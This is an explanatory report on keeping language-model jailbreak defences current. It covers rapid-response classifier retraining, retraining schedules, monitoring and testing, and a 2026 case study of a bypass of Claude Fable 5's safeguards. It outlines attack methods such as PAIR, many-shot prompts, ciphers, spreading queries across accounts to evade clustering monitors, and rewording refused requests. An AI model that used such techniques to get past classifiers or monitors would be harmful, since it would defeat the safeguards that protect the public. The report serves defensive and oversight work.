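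An analyst who learns of a new technique could also search stored conversations to find out who else has used it and when it first appeared. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, and it acknowledges that this policy has real drawbacks with customers. Thirty days of records would not include the first use if it happened six weeks earlier.

Threat intelligence, the collection of information about attackers from forums, criminal markets and exposed files, can reveal a jailbreak that no one has reported. But buyers of the jailbreak kit that Group-IB described may have had about two months to use it before public detection rules covered it, even with someone watching the market.

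Automated searches such as PAIR and Best-of-N leave another kind of trace, because they send many similar queries. An attacker can spread these over many accounts, so the operator has to compare queries across all users. Some systems convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group queries with similar numbers, and have a second language model read a sample from any group that grows large enough. This check is needed because harmless users often send similar queries too. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026) reports that grouping largely stopped standard automated attacks but not attacks adapted to it.

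### Training on variants of an attack

A good fix blocks both the jailbreak the operator has found and the versions people will try next. Peng and colleagues proposed a method for this called rapid response, in which the operator detects new jailbreaks quickly and then aims to block each whole class after seeing only a few examples. They doubted that anyone could build a defense that resists every attack, since people had publicly broken some of the best new defenses within hours of release.

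Peng and colleagues started with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request, a step they call "proliferation". They repeated this about 1,000 times for each strategy, mixed the results with harmless prompts from WildChat, and retrained an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the mixture.

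They tested the method on six kinds of attack, including PAIR, many-shot prompts, Crescendo and ciphers. For each, they also prepared a variant the classifier had not trained on, such as a longer many-shot prompt or a different cipher. The classifier guarded three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

After one example of each attack, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of the unseen variants by 93.6%. Of every 1,000 attacks that had worked before, about four would still work if they used the known method, and about 64 if they used a variant. So a repair that stops nearly all attacks using the reported technique can let through about 16 times as many after a modest change to it.

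The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the observed examples, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across the known methods and the variants, compared with 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of generated attacks. Both training sets were the same size, so the variety of the examples mattered, not just their number.

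Peng and colleagues compared this with four other repairs. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the attack. Rules written from a single example cut the success of known attacks more than fifteenfold but were much less effective against variants. An operator might use such rules as a stopgap while retraining a classifier.

Retraining the classifier barely increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts. This is encouraging, but it probably makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it had trained on other WildChat prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it may have partly adapted to that collection.

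The study is good evidence that a repair needs very few examples, so a monitor that catches only some uses of a new attack could still supply enough. It is weaker evidence about speed, because the researchers did not measure how long an operator would take to detect a jailbreak, check the new classifier and deploy it. They also prepared the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the repaired classifier. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks that evade it.

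Whether rapid response is good enough depends on how much harm an attacker can do before the fix arrives. Peng and colleagues think it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time. A repair after the first few answers could still stop a novice's weapons project that takes many steps, but it would help much less if one answer had already given a hacker a working attack on widely used software.

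### Updating without retraining

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that adapts without retraining a classifier. The system keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies and typical harmful answers, and compares new prompts and answers with it. It searches the web for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to the library.

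When a prompt gets past the input check but the output check catches the answer, the system saves the prompt to the library. Starting without a library, the system detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 attack prompts on average. With a full library, its overall detection rate was between 93% and 94% on three models, compared with 69% to 73% for Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's classifier.

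Adding an entry to a library should be faster than retraining, so this approach could shorten the time needed to build a fix. New entries would still need testing, because a bad one could cause false alarms. The system caught every prompt from two well-known role-play jailbreaks, but only 70% to 77% of PAIR's, which have no fixed wording to match.

Chang and colleagues deliberately chose models with weak safety training, including GPT-3.5, so the results provide little evidence of how much the system would add to a well-defended model. The system also learns nothing from an attack that gets past both checks. A classifier that retrains on its own labels has the same problem with attacks it misses, which is a good reason to have another source of examples, such as active monitoring or reports from outsiders.

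### The Claude Fable 5 case

Few repairs to frontier models have a public timeline. The repair to Claude Fable 5 has one largely because the US government intervened. Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small number of partners could use for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
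| June 11 | Amazon tells senior US officials that its researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's account. The date of Amazon's warning comes from a newsletter, keepingpacenews, in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*.

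Another jailbreak claim, separate from the Amazon finding that the government acted on, appeared soon after the launch. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator said he had used several AI agents to get harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content from the model. Anthropic replied that his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Detection therefore includes deciding whether a reported break is real.

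Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

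The exposure window was at most 22 days if measured from the public launch on June 9 to the new classifier on July 1, but the public could use the model for only about the first three. Shutting it down ended the exposure long before the repair was ready, though it also seriously disrupted ordinary users.

Anthropic built and tested the repair in at most 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. It spent part of that time reviewing Amazon's evidence with the government and has not said when it finished the classifier, so the engineering alone may have taken considerably less time.

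Communication was also a problem. Anthropic said on June 12 that the order did not describe the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the decision. In a June 18 letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House asked the Commerce Department for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic and whether it gave the company a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

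Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the rules did not require them to.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return the model to general use as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter seen by Reuters and summarized by DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

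### Was the bypass serious?

The best-known critic of the decision was Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty program. Anthropic had privately shown her the research paper on the bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the paper described ordinary defensive work and should never have led to export controls.

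By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris pointed out that defenders do this work every day and predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defense. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

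The evidence mostly supports her view that the bypass was minor. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit code that Fable 5 had written for one of those flaws. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools counts as informational, the lowest level.

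However, Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor, and it published the scale after the episode. Kessler gave no technical details that would let outsiders compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's.

Moussouris is less convincing when she says that this was not a bypass. After Fable 5 refused a request, the researchers reworded it and the model did much the same work, which is how a jailbreak works. In Fortune, Kahn (2026) gives a more moderate version of her position, that the jailbreak was easy but the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it. The exploit code and the scripts for testing fixes may even be the same, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop. If so, it would be very hard for a classifier to separate the two uses.

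### What the repair cost

Anthropic's new classifier stops the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Moussouris also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and she was wrong that it would be hard to block. Anthropic has not given a figure for variants, and the repaired classifiers that Peng and colleagues tested were weaker against those. Anthropic says government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

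She was right about the drawback, because the new classifier raised more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defenders were being sent to a weaker model for everyday work, while attackers could use other companies' models. She added that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos 5.

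Neither side published a false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how much work the change disrupted. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though often a worse one. Opus 4.8 was just as capable of finding the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is doubtful that blocking Fable 5 from finding them prevented any harm.

A developer that has to end an exposure window quickly can deploy a broad classifier first, but reducing its false alarms may take months. Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier for Fable 5 on August 7, 59 days after the launch. To rewrite the classifier's rules, Anthropic had to describe harmless uses in detail, consult outside experts, produce new training data, and check that the classifier still caught dangerous requests. The new version still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

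## How often to retrain, retest and review

An operator needs a schedule for handling gradual drift and a separate plan for new techniques. Public evidence supports retraining a classifier about once a month to keep up with drift. The next scheduled retraining will usually come too late for a new technique, and it may not help at all if the classifier labels its own training data.

### Weekly, monthly or every two months

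Piet and colleagues compared retraining intervals on their 2023 jailbreaks. They gave the detector correct labels for the first month and then used self-training, in which each version labels the new prompts that the next version trains on. In the last month of the data, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while one that was never retrained caught 94.5%.

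The two schedules tied, but that month contains fewer than 400 jailbreaks, so each missed about one. A small difference between them would not show up in so few misses.

The interval mattered more when the detector started with only one week of correct labels. An average week of the data contains about 90 jailbreaks. These are the detection rates over the whole period:

| Labels for retraining | False alarm rate | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
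|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's own | 0.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| Correct | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| The detector's own | 1% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Correct | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Without any retraining, this detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks at the lower false alarm rate and 98.0% at the higher one. Self-training every two months was no better than not retraining at the lower rate, and worse at the higher one. This is probably because a longer interval makes the detector label prompts that are less like anything it has trained on, so it makes more mistakes, and the next version is trained on those mistakes.

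Piet and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once. The drop from 97.3% to 95.6% could be partly chance, given the two-point uncertainty in the fixed detector's earlier results. The gap between training on the detector's own labels and training on correct ones is harder to dismiss. Retraining every two months with correct labels beat weekly self-training from the same start, which suggests that good labels matter more than frequent retraining.

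The correct labels in this experiment covered every prompt. At a million prompts a day and ten seconds per prompt, labeling everything would take about 2,800 hours of work a day. Labeling the starting data thoroughly is more realistic. With a full month of correct labels at the start, weekly self-training did as well as weekly retraining with correct labels.

### A schedule for drift

If the miss rate starts at 0.2% and doubles every 1.9 months, as estimated earlier, it would reach about 0.22% after a week, 0.29% after a month and 0.60% after a quarter. These figures are probably too low over short periods, because the study's average miss rate fits a steady rise better than repeated doubling. A steady rise from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months would add about 0.59 percentage points a month.

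The table below assumes that attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and that each retraining brings the miss rate back to 0.2%.

| Retraining interval | Miss rate just before retraining (doubling) | Miss rate just before retraining (steady rise) | Attacks missed per quarter (doubling) | Attacks missed per quarter (steady rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.22% | 0.34% | 190 | 240 |
| Month | 0.29% | 0.79% | 220 | 450 |
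| Quarter | 0.60% | 1.97% | 330 | 990 |

Retraining monthly instead of quarterly would prevent between 110 and 540 misses a quarter. Retraining weekly would prevent another 30 to 210. On either assumption, monthly retraining provides roughly three quarters of the benefit of weekly retraining.

An operator can also base the schedule on the highest miss rate it will accept. The classifier would reach a limit of 0.5% after two and a half months if its miss rate keeps doubling, or after about two weeks if the rate rises steadily. A month falls between the two, but choosing it is a judgment.

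A classifier that attackers can probe may need a shorter interval than these 2023 jailbreaks suggest, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for such a classifier.

### Why a new technique needs a trigger

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day with a new technique, and the classifier catches 14% of them, as the retrained detector did with successful GCG prompts. Each day, 860 attempts get through. If the technique appears at a random point in a weekly retraining schedule, the average wait is 3.5 days, and about 3,010 attempts get through. A fix after one day would limit the total to 860. On a monthly schedule, the average wait is about 15 days, and about 12,900 attempts get through.

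The example exaggerates in some ways, because the main model would refuse some of those attempts and a real technique would start with fewer users. Still, one day of the new technique lets through more attacks than a quarter of drift does under monthly retraining.

The 3.5-day wait also applies only if scheduled retraining would fix the problem, and with self-training it probably wouldn't. In a week, the classifier would label 6,020 of the new attack prompts as harmless and only 980 as attacks, so 86% of its training examples of the technique would be wrong. Retraining every day would only make the classifier learn from these wrong labels sooner.

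Piet and colleagues found that self-training worked in their data because drift was slow enough for nearly all the labels to be right. A sudden change breaks that condition, so the operator needs a way to trigger an update when a new technique appears, and correct examples of it from a monitor, a report or a red-teamer. The operator should also search the stored training data for the technique and correct any wrong labels, which would otherwise remain in every later retraining.

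An alarm can't replace a regular schedule, though. At 1,000 attempts a day, a month of drift at the doubling rate adds less than one miss a day, which no alarm would detect.

### A program of updates

The table sets out a program based on this evidence. Only the retraining interval comes from a direct measurement.

| Activity | When | Main evidence | Check before release | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
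| Monitoring | All the time | Active monitoring caught far more unfamiliar attacks than the retrained detector | Planted attacks set off an alert on every channel | Judgment |
| Scheduled retraining | Monthly, or weekly if the starting labels are few | Weekly and monthly self-training both caught 99.7% | The classifier still catches every old family of attacks, and false alarms stay within budget | Measured on 2023 jailbreaks |
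| Emergency update | Within days of confirming a serious technique that the classifier mostly misses | Each day of delay costs 860 missed attacks in the example | The same tests, plus unseen variants of the new attack | Judgment |
| Fresh red-teaming | Continuously, with a concentrated effort before each major release | Near-zero success rates on old attacks did not predict results against adaptive ones | The operator has fixed or contained serious findings, and old tests still pass | Judgment |
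| Retest | Before any change to the model, its tools or its context length | Longer context windows made many-shot jailbreaking practical | The full set of tests passes on the new configuration | Judgment |

Monitoring comes first because its results trigger all the other steps. Reading random traffic is a poor way to monitor. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million harmless prompts and 200 attacks a day, a classifier that misses 5% of attacks lets ten through each day. Someone who read 1,000 random unflagged prompts from that day would have about a 1% chance of finding one of those attacks.

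Operators have to concentrate their search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the company's defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It describes offline monitoring, in which the company uses more powerful classifiers outside the live system to find jailbreaks. These can be more accurate than the live classifier because no user is waiting for the result. Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

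The operator can base the alarm threshold on the usual number of findings. If offline checks normally turn up two missed attacks a day, seven or more would appear by chance on only about one day in 220. A popular new technique would easily set off an alarm at seven, but a jailbreak that someone uses twice a week would not, so the operator still needs outside reports.

Planted attacks are a good test of the monitor because the operator knows how many there were. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* aims both to find universal jailbreaks and to test whether the company's monitoring detects the vulnerabilities that participants find.

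Planted attacks would also show whether a classifier is running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. Its biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Better retraining would not have helped, because the classifiers were not running, but one planted attack a day on each platform would probably have exposed the gap within days.

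### Emergency updates

Before starting an emergency update, the operator has to confirm that the jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic checked one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and found that the model had not produced some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get dangerous content. This second check matters because a weak example can come from a technique that someone else is using more effectively.

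If the jailbreak is real, the operator next has to decide how fast to respond. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists the factors the company considers, including how widely known the jailbreak is, how universal it is and how much of the model's ability it preserves. The company also weighs the resources each response would take and the effect on legitimate users. Its newer draft severity scale for cybersecurity lets reviewers raise the rating of a jailbreak that will take a long time to patch. An operator could set a deadline for each severity level in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate one during an emergency.

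The operator should also practice responding to new jailbreaks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) recommends drills before deployment, so that a developer can be confident of responding within the planned time. A drill would also show which stage of the response is slowest.

They suggest a separate test of patching for systems where red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak. When someone finds one, the developer makes several variations of it and gives each to a different red-teamer, so one jailbreak yields several measurements of how well the patches hold up. This is a sensible way to test a repair because people keep attacking after the fix, whereas Rapid Response used variants prepared in advance.

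### Fresh attacks and changed models

Red-teaming has to be repeated because attackers' tools improve. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. CNAS links the speed of recent discoveries to the automated technique the institute had announced two months earlier. A red-team result from before February 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to how long the same safeguards would last now.

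Clymer and colleagues argue for continuous testing because a defense's performance between tests is hard to predict. Their hypothetical developer hires skilled contractors, pays them a bonus for successful attacks, and gives none of them a financial stake in the company. It also runs a public bounty and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

The size of a bounty affects how much testing it attracts. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that the top reward pays $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours. If a classifier improves until a jailbreak takes 200 hours, the same reward pays $130 an hour, so a fall in reports might mean only that good testers have found better-paid work.

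Programs can supply more attacks between human tests. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes AI agents that continuously invent attacks and run them against a live classifier. Confirmed attacks that the classifier missed go into its training data, along with harmless prompts it wrongly blocked. According to the abstract, sorting out false positives becomes a problem when machines generate findings in bulk.

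Operators should retest defenses after any change that gives the main model new abilities, even if the classifier stays the same, because longer context windows and new tools have weakened unchanged defenses before. They should probably also retrain linear probes for every new version of the main model. A probe's weights are fitted to one version's activations and may no longer work if further training changes what those activations represent.

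### Tests before release

An update can fix one weakness and create another, so every new classifier must be tested before it replaces the old one. It must still catch old attacks and keep false alarms within a limit the operator set in advance. The system in Bolloju's talk releases a retrained classifier only if it meets both conditions.

The operator should check each family of attacks separately, because an average can hide a loss. After Tehabsim and colleagues updated a detector to catch one family, its average detection of the other eleven on Llama 3 fell, but its average across all twelve rose from about 72% to 75%. An operator who looked only at the overall average would have considered the update a success.

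The tests also have to be large enough. If a classifier catches all of n independent test attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such attacks is below about 3/n. To support a claim that the miss rate is below about 0.3%, the classifier would need to catch 1,000 out of 1,000. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak provide much less evidence, since they are likely to succeed or fail together.

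Measuring the false alarm rate takes even more examples. If the limit is 0.1%, a classifier right at the limit should flag about one of 1,000 harmless prompts. But a classifier with twice that rate would flag none or one about 41% of the time, so it could easily pass. With 100,000 prompts, the two would be easy to tell apart, because they would flag about 100 and 200. Harmless prompts are plentiful, so there is little reason to run a small test.

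Test sets go stale as well. Once developers have trained a classifier on a set of attacks, a high score on that set shows little more than that the classifier has learned those attacks. The old attacks are still useful for catching mistakes in an update, but the operator also needs a second set that it never trains on and keeps adding new attacks to. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe trains on its red team's attacks only through its normal patching process, so that the safeguards don't overfit to that team's strategies.

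The harmless prompts need updating too, because ordinary requests change over time. A recent sample of real traffic, with any attacks removed, is a better test than a curated public dataset.

In an emergency, an operator may decide to exceed its false alarm budget, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This can be reasonable for a short time, but the operator should set a date to review the decision, because a broad classifier flags users' harmless requests and the pressure to improve it fades once the emergency is over.

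### Where saving money backfires

Retraining on all past data takes more compute each time. If every week adds the same amount of data, a detector retrained weekly will process nearly four times as much data in its first year as one retrained every four weeks. Since the two intervals tied in the main experiment, an operator with good starting labels can easily save compute by retraining every four weeks.

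Piet and colleagues also tried retraining on only the prompts that the detector was least sure about, but this worked worse than not retraining at all. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8% with the most uncertain half of the prompts and to 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth, while the detector that they never retrained caught 98.0%. Uncertain prompts are the most informative ones for a person to label, but the detector's own labels for them are the most likely to be wrong.

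Smaller models had a similar problem. TinyLlama almost matched the larger detector when retrained on correct labels, but caught only 94.6% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels. In a second experiment, the researchers froze Llama 3.2 3B and retrained only a small final layer. That version caught 99.9% with correct labels and 95.6% with its own, slightly less than the 96.4% it caught without any retraining. A cheaper model may therefore need more human labeling, which could easily cost more than the model saves in computing power.

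### Published requirements and response times

Published policies contain many deadlines for reports and reviews, but few for repairing a jailbreak. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers of the most capable models on the European market. Developers can comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the code or by other means. The European Commission's enforcement begins on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's own commitments, in a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

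The table compares these with the times in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the example safety case, and CNAS's proposals to the US government.

| Source | Time | What it applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samwald and colleagues | Before release | Reassessing a model after a deliberate change that undermines the earlier safety justification | Rule |
| Samwald and colleagues | 2 to 15 days | First report of a serious incident, depending on the harm | Rule |
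| Samwald and colleagues | 6 months | Updated safety report on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Rule |
| Samwald and colleagues | 12 months, or sooner if safeguards weaken | Review of the developer's whole safety framework | Rule |
| Anthropic (2025) | Often 1 to 10 days | Adjusting a classifier to fix a vulnerability | Company's estimate |
| Anthropic (2025) | Weeks to months | Building a new kind of defense | Company's estimate |
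| Anthropic (2026) | 3 to 6 months | Publishing a risk report | Company policy |
| Clymer and colleagues | 24 hours | Updating the classifiers and the model | Assumption |
| Clymer and colleagues | 1 month | Bringing risk back down after a warning | Assumption |
| CNAS | Monthly | Meetings between government and developers about attacks and defenses | Proposal |

None of these intervals is based on an experiment on how quickly classifiers go stale. A report every six months is useful for accountability but far too infrequent to guide retraining.

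The European code supports testing in response to triggers as well as on a schedule. Developers have to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as a date, wider user access or new abilities. Changes that can require a new assessment include new tools and more computing power for generating answers. The code also calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as an example, but its safeguard commitments set no deadline for fixing a jailbreak.

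The incident deadlines don't fill this gap, because they start when a developer learns that its model was involved in actual harm, such as a death or a serious cyberattack. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause serious harm doesn't trigger them, although it could require the developer to update its safety report.

Outside testers may indirectly set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks. Under the code, a developer generally can't block independent evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. If the developer hasn't fixed a jailbreak they found by then, it risks becoming public. The code makes an exception for findings whose publication would materially increase the risk, which probably covers the worst jailbreaks.

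In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers and says it will continually assess the threat of jailbreaks through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence. This is a useful minimum, but the policy doesn't specify which attacks the comparison uses. It could mean matching the first classifiers' results against the attacks of early 2025, which gets easier every year. It could also mean that breaking the classifiers must take today's attackers as much effort as it took attackers then, which is a much harder standard.

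The safety case's one-month limit for repairs is the closest thing to a reasoned deadline. Clymer and colleagues call the number arbitrary, but they test whether it would be fast enough. They simulate novices who work on a weapon for weeks or months, then suppose that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the developer's risk limit. The one-month response starts only when the developer notices the problem, so the developer has about two months to detect it.

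That margin depends heavily on the settings. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic for one that spreads on social media. It also assumes slow projects, which need the jailbreak to keep working for a long time.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough to stop faster harms, and they leave the problem open. For these harms, an operator has to rely on blocking more requests from the start or restricting who can use the model.
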